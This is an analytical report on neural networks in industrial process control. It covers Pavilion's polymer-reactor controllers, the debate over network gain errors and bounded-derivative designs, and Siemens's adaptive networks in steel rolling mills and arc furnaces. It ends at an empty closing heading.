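Erdölchemie, a German company owned equally by Bayer and BP's German subsidiary, installed Process Perfecter on a gas-phase polyethylene reactor at Worringen, along with Property Predictor, Pavilion's soft sensor for product quality. Chemical Online's *Erdölchemie Standardizes on Process Perfecter*, an undated trade article, reports the company's statement that production rose by 10%, more than the 3% to 5% it had expected. The plant manager, Michael Muller, said the project had paid for itself within a few months.

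This account has an advantage over the one from Cedar Bayou because it comes from a customer, but that customer was not impartial. BP owned half of Erdölchemie, licensed the reactor technology to it and had formed an alliance with Pavilion to develop software for other licensees. The article also announced that Erdölchemie had chosen Pavilion as its only supplier of advanced control for polymers.

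The figures also use several baselines. Muller said output had passed 200% of the original design capacity and catalyst use had fallen to 15% of the design level. A plant that far from its design must have changed in many ways, so neither number measures the effect of the controller. The 10% increase is more useful, although the article doesn't specify the comparison period, and beating a forecast doesn't show that the controller was better than another one. Muller also reported 500 to 1,000 extra tons of saleable product a year. That can hardly be the whole 10%, since the plant would then make only 5,000 to 10,000 tons a year. It may refer to plastic saved during grade changes. He added that the project had taught staff how far they could push the reactor, which was leading to improvements unrelated to the controller.

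Some of the gains may also have come from more consistent control across shifts. Automation World's *Pavilion produces polypropylene properly* reports that a polypropylene plant improved product consistency by 35% and reduced variability in the reactors by 30%. A speaker in the article says that each shift operator runs the plant a little differently, while the controller is "like the 'best operator' all the time". Any competent automatic controller would remove some of that variation, even without a neural network.

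Rockwell Automation (2023), which now owns Pavilion's technology, describes an unnamed polyethylene producer that could run grade transitions that were impossible with its old controls. The producer then formed an alliance with the vendor that covered its joint ventures and licensees. This account is so similar to the BP and Erdölchemie one that both may describe the same project, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

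In *Perspectives on Industrial Reactor Control 2*, Schnelle and Richards review 25 years of reactor control at DuPont, where they both worked. They list ten types of reactor, several of them for polymers, that gained MPC during that period. The benefits they describe include controlling several interacting variables together, running closer to limits and managing transitions. They want MPC software to include nonlinear modelling tools, but they list neural networks for estimating unmeasured quantities among the technologies that had not caught on. Fitted models, they say, had predicted less well than people originally hoped. DuPont evidently got much of the value from MPC itself, which makes it harder to credit the neural network with all of Pavilion's results.

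Nonlinear control did last in this industry. Da Silva and colleagues find that almost all advanced control of polyethylene this century has used nonlinear MPC. Their own design partly resembles Pavilion's. They use neural soft sensors to help estimate the steady-state gains for melt index and density, and they model the timing separately using records, expert knowledge and some plant tests. They estimate a benefit of about $792,000 a year. Their control tests are simulations that use the same model for the plant and the controller, so the tests cannot show what happens when the model is wrong.

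### What did the network decide?

At each interval, a controller of this type compares the plant's measurements with its last predictions. It adds the difference to its next predictions, which corrects a steady error in the model much as a laboratory result corrects a soft sensor. Before planning its moves, it also checks which inputs it can adjust. If a valve is already fully open, the optimiser can only close it, and if an operator has taken over a loop, the controller treats that input as a disturbance.

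| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which grade to make next | Plant staff |
| Where the inputs should settle for that grade | An optimiser, using the network as its model |
| How strongly each input affects each output | The network, within any bounds the engineers set |
| How quickly the outputs respond | The linear dynamic model |
| The size and timing of each move | A second optimisation, within fixed limits |
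| The valve positions | The basic control loops |

The network only supplied a model. An optimiser with an explicit objective used that model to choose control moves within limits that people had set. An engineer could inspect the gains, narrow their bounds, or compare the previous day's prediction with what the reactor did.

Even so, the network had considerable influence, because it affected both where the controller moved the reactor and the gains used on the way there. The input limits held however wrong the network was, but they have to be wide in a reactor that makes many grades, unless engineers change them with each grade. For example, a hydrogen range that allows both film and injection-moulding grades includes settings that would ruin either one.

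## Why can an accurate network be a dangerous control model?

To correct a melt index, a controller needs an estimate of how much a little more hydrogen will change the index. The model's slope provides this estimate of the process gain. A network can predict the melt index well and still get the slope badly wrong, because ordinary training only compares its outputs with measured outputs.

### Good predictions with bad slopes

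Suppose the melt index in some plant is exactly 2*u*, where *u* is the hydrogen, between 1 and 3 units. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) A fitted model has a slight ripple:

$$\hat{y}=2u+0.05\sin(50u)$$

The model's error never exceeds 0.05 on values between 2 and 6, which may well be smaller than the laboratory's measurement error. But its slope is 2 + 2.5 cos(50*u*), which swings between −0.5 and 4.5 and is negative over about a fifth of the range. An engineer who looked only at the prediction errors would approve this model. Real networks seldom ripple so regularly, but any small error that changes quickly with *u* produces a large error in the slope.

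The effect on control is easiest to see with a very simple controller, which divides the present error *e* by the model's gain *ĝ*, makes that move and waits for the process to settle. If the true gain is *g*, the output changes by *ge*/*ĝ*, and the remaining error is

$$e_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\frac{g}{\hat g}\right)e$$

If the model's gain is correct, the controller removes the error in one move. If the model's gain is twice the true value, each move leaves half the error, so the controller removes it slowly. If the model's gain is half the true value, each move reverses the error's sign without reducing its size, so the process oscillates, and with an even lower model gain the oscillation grows.

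If the model's gain has the wrong sign, the error grows without oscillating. When the true gain is 0.5 and the model's is −0.5, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. Correcting only a fraction of the error each time helps when the gain has the wrong size, but even a small move in the wrong direction increases the error.

In *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator*, a patent that AspenTech filed in 2001, Turner, Guiver and colleagues (2008) criticize conventional training because a network can fit two well-recorded operating regions and still behave arbitrarily between them. The network's slope there hardly matters for a soft sensor that only displays an estimate, but a controller depends on it when moving the plant from one region to the other.

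### The argument for never using networks

In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003), Turner and Guiver gave ten overlapping reasons why neural networks should never be part of a control system that directly affects a plant. The reasons come down to six complaints. A network can have zero gain or a gain of the wrong sign, and it cannot extrapolate. A controller cannot reliably invert it, meaning work backwards from a desired output to the inputs. It also needs expensive data and retraining, and so many guards that there is little point in using it.

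Both men worked for AspenTech, Pavilion's competitor, and their paper promotes a new AspenTech controller, Apollo, built on their alternative. The argument also applied to an earlier AspenTech product, Aspen Target, which contained a neural network. Qin and Badgwell list a 2000 paper by Turner and Guiver among the references for Aspen Target. But the 2003 paper uses Pavilion's patent as its example of a network that engineers had to restrain.

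The evidence is mostly mathematical, and Turner and Guiver report no accidents or bad batches caused by a network. They also plot the slope of a network trained on industrial data until its error on separate test data reached a minimum. The slope falls to zero where the network extrapolates, and they interpret the curve as reflecting where the data lay.

Turner (2007), in *Automated product grade transitions, exposing the inherent and latent dangers*, extends the objection to networks "directly or indirectly" involved in moving valves, which would cover a soft sensor that feeds a controller. He is most worried about grade transitions, which he ranks as the most safety-critical procedures in a plant apart from start-up and shutdown. He calls the paper an industrial case study, but its abstract mentions no incident, only an examination of the properties of networks and guidance on good practice.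 The case therefore rests on what could happen, and it comes from people who sell a rival product, although the mathematics doesn't depend on trusting them.

### Zero gain

A common unit in a neural network is the hyperbolic tangent, *y* = tanh(*u*), which rises steeply in the middle and levels off towards −1 and 1. Its gain is

$$\frac{dy}{du}=1-\tanh^2(u)$$

The gain is 1 at *u* = 0, about 0.07 at *u* = 2 and about 0.01 at *u* = 3. To raise *y* by 0.1 from these points, a controller that divides by the gain calculates moves in *u* of about 0.1, 1.4 and 10. At *u* = 3, the model's output is already 0.995 and cannot exceed 1, so no move could raise it by 0.1. The controller still calculates a move of 10 because it uses only the local slope. If the curve levels off only because the training data ended there, and the plant's true gain is still 0.5, that move raises *y* by 5.

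Turner and Guiver argue that zero gain in the model means infinite gain in the controller. That is true of a controller that inverts the model, but many controllers also penalise large moves. Suppose the controller minimises (*e* − *ĝ*Δ*u*)² + λ(Δ*u*)², where Δ*u* is the move and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best move is then

$$\Delta u=\frac{\hat g\,e}{\hat g^2+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.01 and an error of 0.1, the moves at the three points are about 0.10, 0.47 and 0.10. At exactly zero gain, the controller stops using that input. The product may then drift off target, which is bad but much less violent than a move of 10. According to Qin and Badgwell, Aspen Target had such a penalty, unlike Pavilion's controller.

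The paper also claims that no training method can remove the problem. That is true of a network made only of tanh units, but adding a direct linear connection from input to output avoids the problem. For example, *y* = tanh(*u*) + 0.3*u* keeps the gain above 0.3 everywhere.

### Gain inversion

A single tanh unit with a positive weight always slopes upwards, but a network adds up many units, some with negative weights. For example, the function tanh(*u*) − 0.8 tanh(*u* − 2) has a slope, or gain, of 0.94 at *u* = 0 and −0.73 at *u* = 2. If the true gain is positive at both points, the controller will close a valve at *u* = 2 when it should open it.

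A network trained on plant records can also get the sign of a gain wrong. When a tray in a distillation column gets cold, the temperature loop adds steam, so the records contain many moments when the tray is cold and steam flow is high. A network fitted to those records, without the measurements that would explain why the tray was cold, could wrongly predict that adding steam cools the tray.

One remedy is to train the slope as well as the output. Erik Hartman published a method for this in 2000, and *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, a patent document, describes training with one objective for fitting the data and another for keeping the gains within limits that the user sets. If the gain should be at least *g*<sub>min</sub>, a simple version minimises

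$$E=\sum_k\big(y_k-f(x_k)\big)^2+\mu\sum_j\max\!\Big(0,\;g_{\min}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}(x_j)\Big)^2$$

The first sum is the usual prediction error. The second adds a penalty wherever the slope at a checked point *x<sub>j</sub>* is too low, and μ sets the balance between the two. The method in the patent adjusts μ during training.

Turner and Guiver rightly object that this checks the slope at only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. With seven inputs, as in the Cedar Bayou controller, ten values of each input make ten million combinations. Training also balances the penalty against the fit, so some violations can remain even at the checked points. However, the slope of a smooth network cannot change arbitrarily fast, so a check at one point is some evidence about its neighbours. That evidence is weakest far from any checked point.

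*Improving Robustness of Machine Learning Modeling of Nonlinear Processes* (2023) proposes networks with a low Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on how fast the output can change with the input. The cap makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, but it does not prevent a gain of the wrong sign. A cap of 1 allows a gain of −0.5 even where the true gain is 0.5.

### Predicting beyond the data

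Turner and Guiver show that a network can extrapolate even when every input is within its historical range. Suppose hydrogen has ranged from 1 to 3 units and ethylene feed from 10 to 30, and operators have always raised them together. The controller then evaluates raising hydrogen to 3 while the feed stays at 10. Both values are within their ranges, but the plant has never run at that combination, and a separate check on each input, like the one in Skeirik's patent, would allow it.

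MPC does this routinely, because it usually assumes that disturbances stay constant while it calculates its moves. This objection is the most persuasive because it concerns ordinary operation rather than rare emergencies. A linear model has no data for the new combination either, and its prediction may also be wrong, but its gain stays the same, whereas a network's gain there could be almost anything.

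Pavilion's reply was the "extrapolating gain-constrained network", which Derek Horn, one of its business managers, describes in Process Engineering's *Easy as APC* (2004). The training can include synthetic points outside the recorded conditions. These have no target output and serve only to control how the network behaves between and beyond the data. They extend Hartman's kind of check, but they can't cover every condition. Engineers can also add linear units to the network, or have the software continue in a straight line from the edge of the known region, using the gain at that edge. Fixed limits on the sign and size of the gain, applied outside the network, act as a failsafe for unacceptable gains that the training doesn't prevent.

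Researchers still use the straight-line method. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* applies it separately to each hidden unit that exceeds its usual limits, because such units eventually level off.

Another of Pavilion's methods used a physical model to extrapolate. In *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, Martin (2002) first corrects a physical model with a network. He then uses the combined model to generate data well beyond normal operation and trains a second network on those data. Martin says the procedure guarantees extrapolation to whatever degree the application needs. It does guarantee that the second network has data in that range, but the accuracy of those data depends on the physical model and on how its correction behaves in conditions the plant has never seen.

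AspenTech's answer in Aspen Target was to fade the network out. As Qin and Badgwell describe it, the model adds a network's output to a linear model, and the software continuously calculates a "model confidence index". When the index is poor, the software gradually turns the network off:

$$y=Cx+Du+c\,N(x,u)$$

Here *x* is the present state of the process, *C* and *D* are the fixed coefficients of the linear part, *N* is the network, and *c* sets how much the network contributes, from 1 (full use) to 0 (linear model only). The controller therefore relies on the familiar linear model outside the range of the data.

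Fading out the network can itself create a false gain. Suppose the linear part has a gain of 1, the network adds a constant 2 near the edge of the data, and *c* falls from 1 to 0 as *u* rises by one unit. Over that unit, the linear part adds 1 and the fading removes 2, so the prediction falls by 1 and the combined model has a gain of −1, although neither part has a negative gain. A controller can avoid this by holding *c* constant while it calculates the slope, but its prediction will still shift as *c* changes. Pavilion's blend of a network with a physical model has the same problem.

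### Inputs with nearly the same effect

Some models are hard to invert even when every gain looks reasonable. Take two inputs and two outputs with these gains:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta y_1\\ \Delta y_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta u_1\\ \Delta u_2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each input changes the second output about twice as much as it changes the first, so the inputs do almost the same thing. To raise the first output by 0.1 and leave the second alone, the controller has to use the small difference between them, which requires moves of about 5 and −10. Turner and Guiver are right that a limit on each individual gain won't catch this.

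They are less convincing when they treat it as a defect of neural networks. Liu and Sharma, in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, find the same problem in a linear model of a polymer reactor, where a feed flow and the jacket temperature have nearly equal gains. Their gains are 21.15 and 21.03 for molecular weight, and −0.03412 and −0.03391 for composition. Liu and Sharma advise always checking for such pairs before putting a model into service, and the software has a tool for repairing them.

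Linear MPC had needed protection against near-identical responses since the 1980s. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulation of a refinery unit in which an oxygen analyser fails, leaving the controller with two temperatures that respond in much the same way. A supervisory routine drops one of them. Without that routine, the controller makes erratic moves. A network complicates the problem because its gains vary, so two inputs may have distinct effects in one operating region and nearly identical effects in another.

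### Retraining and guards

Turner and Guiver argue that a plain network becomes useless when the plant moves outside the network's training data, and that the owner must then wait months for new records or pay for more tests to retrain it. They argue that a linear model would still give rudimentary control. They give no cost figures, and drift also degrades linear models, as the Japanese soft-sensor users found. The advantage of a linear model is probably real but smaller than the paper suggests.

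Turner and Guiver object to the guards by asking who would feel safe in a car whose driver needed such protection. They compare a network to a control valve that sticks at random and sometimes works backwards, which no plant would accept even with ordinary valves installed around it. But plants also protect against failures in equipment they trust. Good valves and well-tuned loops have shutdowns and relief valves behind them, and linear MPC has limits on its moves.

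A stronger version of the complaint is that the guards may have to hold the network so close to a linear model that it adds complexity without any benefit. Pavilion's controller had adjustable bounds, so this restriction could be made tighter or looser.

### The bounded derivative network

Turner and Guiver's alternative puts the limits into the mathematical form of the model. An ordinary network has tanh units in its output, so its slope can do many things. They put tanh units into the slope, and integrate to get the output. Since the integral of tanh(*u*) is log cosh(*u*), using natural logarithms, their example of a single unit is

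$$y=\log\cosh(u)+1.1u$$

Differentiating gives the gain:

$$\frac{dy}{du}=\tanh(u)+1.1$$

Because tanh(*u*) always lies between −1 and 1, the gain lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every possible input, whether or not anyone has checked it. The curve approaches a straight line with a slope of 0.1 far to the left and one with a slope of 2.1 far to the right. The table shows the gain and the move that each function implies for a rise of 0.1 in *y*.

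| *u* | Gain of tanh(*u*) | Move | Gain of log cosh(*u*) + 1.1*u* | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 2.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.10 | 0.05 |

The linear term, 1.1*u*, is needed to remove the danger of inversion. The slope of log cosh alone is tanh(*u*), which is negative whenever *u* is negative, and adding 1.1*u* makes the slope positive everywhere. Liu and Sharma suggest, incorrectly, that log cosh is enough by itself.

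A full network combines many such units. With one input, it has the form

$$y=a+bu+\sum_j v_j\log\cosh(w_ju+c_j)$$

$$b-\sum_j|v_jw_j|\;\le\;\frac{dy}{du}\;\le\;b+\sum_j|v_jw_j|$$

Training can then fit the weights to the data while keeping these two sums within the engineer's limits. The true range of the gain may be narrower than the formula gives, because the units needn't all reach their extremes together. The guarantee is therefore safe but sometimes stricter than necessary, which can reduce the model's accuracy.

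The limits also restrict what the network can represent. Turner and Guiver call their design a universal approximator, meaning that with enough units it can come as close as desired to any continuous function. The 2001 patent application, which appears to cover the same idea, describes its invention as "not a universal approximator". Both descriptions can be correct, because the design is very flexible without limits but cannot follow a curve that turns downwards if its gain must be positive.

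On industrial polypropylene data, the bounded network explained 93% of the variation in melt flow index, and its gain for hydrogen changed smoothly. This shows that the network could fit the data well despite its limits, but Turner and Guiver don't report how a plain network did on the same data, so it doesn't show that the bounded design was better. They also report more than 30 applications in polymer plants. SABIC's IT manager credited Apollo with faster transitions and less off-specification material at the company's polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, but gave no figures. The transitions plotted in the paper are simulated.

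The claim of "guaranteed global invertibility" is too strong if it covers controllers with several inputs and outputs. The gains in the two-input example above all lie between 1 and 4, so a bounded network could have exactly those gains and lead to the same enormous moves.

Pavilion arrived at a similar design. Its 2004 software allowed user-defined unit functions as well as linear units. *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* claims a model with a linear part and an "integrated sigmoid", which bends at most once and approaches a straight line at each end. This combination is very close to log cosh(*u*) + 1.1*u*.

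### What limits on the gain leave open

A control loop can be unstable even if the gain is guaranteed to stay within limits. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 2.1, and at some point the model's gain is 0.1 and the plant's is 2.1. The simple controller described earlier would then multiply its error by 1 − 21 = −20 at every move. The limits alone would prevent this only if the upper one were less than twice the lower one, which would allow only mild nonlinearity. The alternative is to correct less than about a tenth of the error at each move, which makes control slow wherever the model is right.

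The limits can also be wrong. In Liu and Sharma's tutorial for DMC3, AspenTech's current software, the user enters a minimum and maximum gain for each input. For the effect of hydrogen on melt index, the tutorial starts with 0 and 10,000. Lowering the maximum to 100 reduces the model's error from 0.022 to 0.010. A minimum of 0 prevents inversion but still allows a gain very close to zero, which can cause the controller to make large moves. The signs in the tutorial come from plots of a model already fitted to the same data. If that first model had a sign wrong, the limit would prevent the new model from correcting it. An engineer needs some independent reason for the sign, such as the chemistry or a plant test.

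Sometimes the gain changes sign within the operating range, so no fixed sign is correct. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Process with Steady-State Gain Inversion* (2020) describes a reactor at Dow that makes ethylene oxide over a silver catalyst. (In the title, "gain inversion" means a real change of sign in the plant; elsewhere in this report it means a modelling error.) A little chlorine on the catalyst raises the selectivity, the share of the ethylene that becomes ethylene oxide, but too much lowers it. The best operating point is the peak of this curve, where the true gain is zero, and it moves with the reactor's temperature and the age of the catalyst. A controller using a model restricted to positive gains would always call for more chlorine, even past the peak.

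Dow's controller instead keeps estimating where the peak is. It has been running since October 2018, and the company reports an average improvement in selectivity of 0.5 to 1 percent over its previous method, at similar catalyst ages and production rates. The loop can still become unstable if the model and the plant are on opposite sides of the peak, so the estimate of the peak's position provides much of the protection that a fixed limit provides elsewhere.

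Limits on the gain also don't help with a faulty sensor, such as the misreading thermometer on the methanol column. They are also based on the plant as it was when someone set them. If a new catalyst raises the true gain to 6, a limit that holds the model's gain at 2.1 stops the model from learning the new value. The simple controller then multiplies its error by about −1.9 each time, and the oscillation grows.

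### Deep-learning controllers

Larger networks have the same weakness. *Apparatus and Methods to Build a Reliable Deep Learning Controller* (2022), a patent application, begins from the observation that deep-learning models describe complex processes accurately but often lack the properties that closed-loop control needs. Its method trains the network without any limits and repairs the gains afterwards. At the current operating point, the software calculates the network's gains and looks for the nearest set *G* that obeys the engineer's rules:

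$$\min_G\left\|\frac{\partial y}{\partial u}-G\right\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{\text{low}}\le G\le g_{\text{high}}$$

For a single gain, this means moving it to the nearest limit. If the network's gain is −0.5 and the allowed range is 0.1 to 2.1, the controller uses 0.1. The rules can also fix the ratio between two gains, so that the controller doesn't exploit a small and possibly false difference between inputs with nearly the same effect. The corrected gains apply only near the point where the software calculated them, for example within 10% of an input's operating range. Beyond that, the software calculates and corrects them again.

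This checks the gains at the points the controller actually uses, which answers much of the objection to sampled training. But it doesn't correct the network's prediction, so the prediction and the corrected gain can imply different effects for the same move. The application lets engineers waive a sign rule where the plant's gain really changes sign, and states that unnecessary rules introduce errors. AspenTech, whose engineers once argued that networks should never control a plant, now advertises its DMC3 control software on the product page *Aspen Inferential Qualities* as including deep learning "that incorporates process safeguards".

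Other researchers start from a controller with known guarantees. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, use a network as the decision rule. When the plant model and the limits are linear, the moves MPC would choose follow a set of linear rules, each valid in its own region of operating conditions. The network reproduces those rules exactly, so it starts with the original controller's stability guarantee. Extra layers allow it to learn nonlinear behaviour later, and their weights initially cancel so that they add nothing at the start.

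In case studies of a pendulum and a chemical reactor, the method did much better than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, especially where there were safety limits. But the stability guarantee applies to the linear model, which only approximates the plant. Once training changes the extra layers, Braniff and Tian claim "heuristic confidence" that the network will do at least as well as the linear controller it started from.

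## How did steel mills use networks that kept learning?

Rolling mills change faster than most chemical plants. Their rolls wear with every strip, and the next strip may be a different steel. From the early 1990s Siemens, the German engineering company, supplied mills with neural networks that adjusted their own weights in service, which is called online adaptation. This suits mills well because they measure every strip they roll. *Neural Networks for Process Control in Steel Manufacturing* (Schlang, Broese and colleagues, 1997) gave 9,000 strips as about a month's production. That is some 300 new examples a day, whereas a soft sensor in a chemical plant might get a handful of laboratory results.

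### Why a mill has to predict

In a hot strip mill, a roughing mill flattens a glowing slab of steel into a strip. The strip then runs through a finishing mill, a row of about seven stands whose rolls squeeze it thinner. Water cools it, and a coiler winds it up.

A computer sets the gap between each pair of rolls before the strip arrives. The strip comes out thicker than that gap, because it pushes the rolls apart and stretches the steel frame that holds them. Roscheisen, Hofmann and Tresp, in *Neural Control for Rolling Mills*, put the stretch at several millimetres under a force of several thousand tons. The guaranteed tolerance was typically 20 micrometres, or 0.02 mm. In simplified form, the thickness is

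$$h=s+\frac{F}{M}$$

where *s* is the gap, *F* is the rolling force and *M* is the stiffness of the frame. Suppose the stiffness is 500 tonnes per millimetre and the model predicts a force of 1,500 tonnes. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The frame will stretch by 3 mm, so a 5 mm strip needs a gap of 2 mm. If the force turns out to be 1,575 tonnes, the strip is 5.15 mm thick, and a 5% error in the force has produced more than seven times the permitted error in thickness.

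Feedback can correct thickness errors only once there is steel between the rolls. In the Siemens patent *Method and device for conducting a process in a controlled system*, Broese, Gramckow and colleagues (1997) explain that a mill can't measure the thickness in the gap directly and has to calculate it from the gap setting and the measured force. The control then takes time to settle, and the start of the strip comes out at the wrong thickness, so a better prediction reduces the amount of steel wasted.

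Mills already had physical models for this, with large tables of coefficients that the software adapted separately for each material and thickness class, so adapting the coefficients for one class didn't help with the next. Roscheisen and colleagues report that this was partly why starting up a new mill took several months.

### A physical model with a learned correction

Roscheisen and colleagues worked with data from a mill that was still being installed. The data covered about 200 kinds of steel, only a few of which appeared more than 100 times. A network with so little data could produce absurd forces for the rarer steels, so they treated the physical model as a source of evidence alongside the measurements. Their network had units that each covered one region of operating conditions, and the best output for region *i* was

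$$c_i=\frac{\sum_m y_m+k\,b_i}{n_i+k}$$

Here *b<sub>i</sub>* is the physical model's prediction, the *y<sub>m</sub>* are the *n<sub>i</sub>* forces measured in that region, and *k* represents how noisy the measurements are compared with the model's uncertainty. If *k* is 4 and the model predicts 1,500 tonnes, the output stays at 1,500 in a region with no measurements. Four strips with an average measured force of 1,600 tonnes move the output to 1,550, and 36 such strips move it to 1,590.

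They trained the network on a mixture of measurements and examples generated by the physical model, with 80% of the mixture coming from the model. On strips held back from training, the network's mean squared error was 16% lower than that of the best-tuned physical model. An ordinary network of the kind described earlier, also trained with the physical model's examples, had an error 3% lower. Without those examples, none of the networks improved on the existing method. The tests used recorded data, but they support keeping the physical model.

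Siemens's later designs kept the physical model running in the mill and had the network correct it. Broese and colleagues describe three ways of combining the model's estimate *y<sub>M</sub>* with the network's output *y<sub>N</sub>*:

$$y=y_M+y_N,\qquad y=y_M\,y_N,\qquad y=y_M(1+y_N)$$

If the model predicts 1,500 tonnes, network outputs of 60, 1.04 and 0.04 in the three formulas respectively all give 1,560. If the model predicts 3,000 tonnes, the same outputs give 3,060 by addition and 3,120 by either form of multiplication. The choice of formula also affects the prediction for an unfamiliar strip. Each unit in these networks responds only to conditions near its own region, so the units' plain sum falls to zero far from all the regions. The first and third formulas then leave the physical model's estimate unchanged, but the second would predict zero force. This is presumably why the patent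 pairs the second formula with a different network, whose last layer forms a ratio of two sums and so doesn't fall to zero.

Before each strip arrives, the computer calculates the mill's settings from planned or estimated values, such as the expected temperature. Instruments take measurements while the strip is in the mill. Afterwards the computer repeats the calculation with the measured inputs, compares the result with the measured force and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. It uses the measured inputs so that the network doesn't learn to correct the force model for errors in the estimates. For example, if a strip arrives 20 degrees colder than planned, it needs more force because of its temperature, and the force model shouldn't be corrected for that.

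Only the network changes after every strip. Engineers can occasionally retune the physical model using data from many strips, but Broese and colleagues say adapting it continuously would take much more computing.

In *Neural Computation in Steel Industry* (1999), Schlang, Feldkeller and colleagues stated the company's rule that networks in its rolling-mill automation "always complement (but never replace)" physical models. They argued that only the physical model lets a mill operate in conditions it has never met and lets engineers interpret the results. Schlang and colleagues had also written in 1997 that an exceptionally large correction can reveal a serious error in either the physical model or the network, a check that isn't available when a network works alone.

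Siemens first tried standard networks in steel plants, training them once and then leaving them unchanged, but these attempts failed. Schlang and colleagues attribute the failures to process drift, the large number of inputs and strongly clustered data. The data covered many strips of a few common steels, with large empty regions between them where a network's predictions are least reliable.

The evidence for keeping the physical model is stronger on reliability than on accuracy. In *Reliable roll force prediction in cold mill using multiple neural networks* (1997), a study of rolling unheated steel, Cho, Cho and Yoon trained one network to predict the force directly and another to correct the existing model. Each improved accuracy by 30% to 50%. Combining both networks with the model made the system more reliable. So with enough data, a network can do well on ordinary strips without the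 physical model, and the strongest reason to keep the model is to handle unusual strips.

### What did continued learning achieve?

Siemens tested online adaptation by starting two copies of the same trained network on the same sequence of strips. Both corrected a physical model that predicted the strip's temperature after the finishing mill. One copy kept learning, and its error stayed at about 1 kelvin. The other, which had fixed weights, was almost as accurate at first, but its error rose to as much as 8 kelvins over about 3,000 strips. At strip 1,900, the researchers copied the fixed network and let the copy learn. Within 100 strips, or about eight hours at 300 strips a day, the copy's error was close to that of the network that had been learning all along.

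This is better evidence than most in the industry, because the two copies differed only in whether they learned. It shows that the correction had to keep changing, but not that a neural network had to supply it, since a simple running offset would also have removed some of the drift. Schlang and colleagues tested the need for a network more directly in a simulation with data from the cold mill at Voest, an Austrian steelmaker. An adaptive network was 25% more accurate than an adaptive linear correction of the rolling force.

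In the cooling section, the physical model uses one equation to describe how heat moves through the strip and another to estimate how readily heat passes from the strip to the water. The network corrects that estimate, for example according to the type of steel. The computer then calculates how much water will bring the strip to the desired temperature at the coiler. At one mill, which was probably difficult to control because it had a very short cooling section and made more than 250 kinds of steel, networks helped to cut the temperature error from 22 to 15 kelvins.

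Collecting training data also took too long for a new mill, because a representative set of examples requires several thousand strips, or several weeks of production. Siemens therefore developed "initialisation learning", which starts with a very small network that learns from every strip while the mill relies mainly on the physical model. Once enough data have accumulated, the computer trains a larger network in the background, which then replaces the smaller one. The network reaches its full size after several such steps. After about 2,000 strips, it predicted temperature as well as networks trained in advance, and it did better than the conventional adaptive method.

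By 1997 Siemens had installed more than 100 neural networks worldwide, though one mill can use several, for instance one for each stand. A map in the 1999 paper shows about 25 rolling-mill sites that had neural control or were getting it. That is substantial next to the 49 neural controllers that MPC vendors reported in the same period, although sites and controllers are not directly comparable. The accuracy figures come from Siemens's own researchers, and none is a customer's audited saving.

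### Where the network did more than correct a model

Mills did not always follow the rule that networks should complement physical models. A strip's width changes as the finishing mill thins it, but the width can be adjusted only earlier, by vertical rolls called edgers in the roughing mill. Mills therefore rolled strips several millimetres too wide and trimmed off the excess. According to the 1997 paper, no adequate physical model of this change in width existed, so a network learned to predict it from past strips. *Method and apparatus for rolling a metal strip*, a patent on this task, describes comparing the network's prediction with the measured change after each strip and adapting the weights. The network reduced the average excess by 1 mm, which Schlang and colleagues valued at several million German marks a year. An unusually bad prediction could still make a strip too narrow to sell,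 and mills had no physical estimate to check the prediction against.

The short-stroke controller went further, because its network determined how the edgers moved. If the edgers keep a constant gap, the ends of the strip come out narrower than the middle, a shape mill engineers call a fishtail. Hydraulic cylinders can open the edgers briefly as each end passes. The right movement depends on all the rolling that follows, since the strip may go back and forth through the rolls several times and change shape in each pass.

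A physical model can predict the shape that a given set of movements will produce. Finding the movements that give a rectangular end is the reverse problem, and the computers of the time couldn't solve it quickly enough while respecting all the equipment's limits. Siemens did this work in advance, while training the network. The network output a movement, the physical model calculated the resulting shape, and the software worked out how each part of the movement had contributed to the error. The software then adjusted the network's weights, with the equipment's limits built into the training. In the mill, the network gave the movement immediately.

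The physical model was therefore used to train the network and did not provide a second estimate that could catch an error as the network acted. A bad movement would spoil only the ends of a strip, and this limits the damage more than the network's design does. *Optimizing the band width at the band ends on a mill train*, a patent on the same task, describes a more restricted output, in which networks choose the parameters of a predefined curve for the edgers and keep learning from measured strips. A European research project, summarised in CORDIS's *Development of steel strip width model control*, developed methods for sorting and handling the noisy data that such a controller needs. Faster computers have since made other approaches possible, and *Model-Based Optimization of Short Stroke Control in Roughing Mills* (Werner, Kurz and colleagues, 2017) applies model-based optimisation to the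 problem.

### Electric arc furnaces

An electric arc furnace melts scrap with arcs between large electrodes and the metal. An arc's power depends on its length, which changes as the scrap shifts and melts, so a regulator constantly raises and lowers the electrodes. Siemens combined a physical model of the furnace with an adaptive network and used an optimiser to choose the electrical targets, which conventional control loops then held. The operator decided how to balance fast melting, which needs maximum power, against heat damage to the furnace.

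Krupp Nirosta tested the system at a pilot plant in Bochum, Germany, in January 1994. From September it ran the company's main stainless-steel furnace, which produced 150 tonnes per melt. The 1997 paper gives an energy saving of around a million dollars a year, projected from the pilot plant. *A neural network controller* describes a similar arrangement in SIMELT, Siemens's electrode control system, where an additional loop applies a correction factor to the current or impedance and the regulator moves the electrodes.

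Staib and Staib (1995), in *Control system for electric arc furnace*, patented a rival American design that gave the network more authority. Their regulator is built from neural networks whose weights change automatically during operation in response to an error signal. The network's mistakes are easier to contain in Siemens's arrangement, because a wrong correction gives the conventional loops a poor target but those loops still control the electrodes.

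### Learning in service creates a second feedback loop

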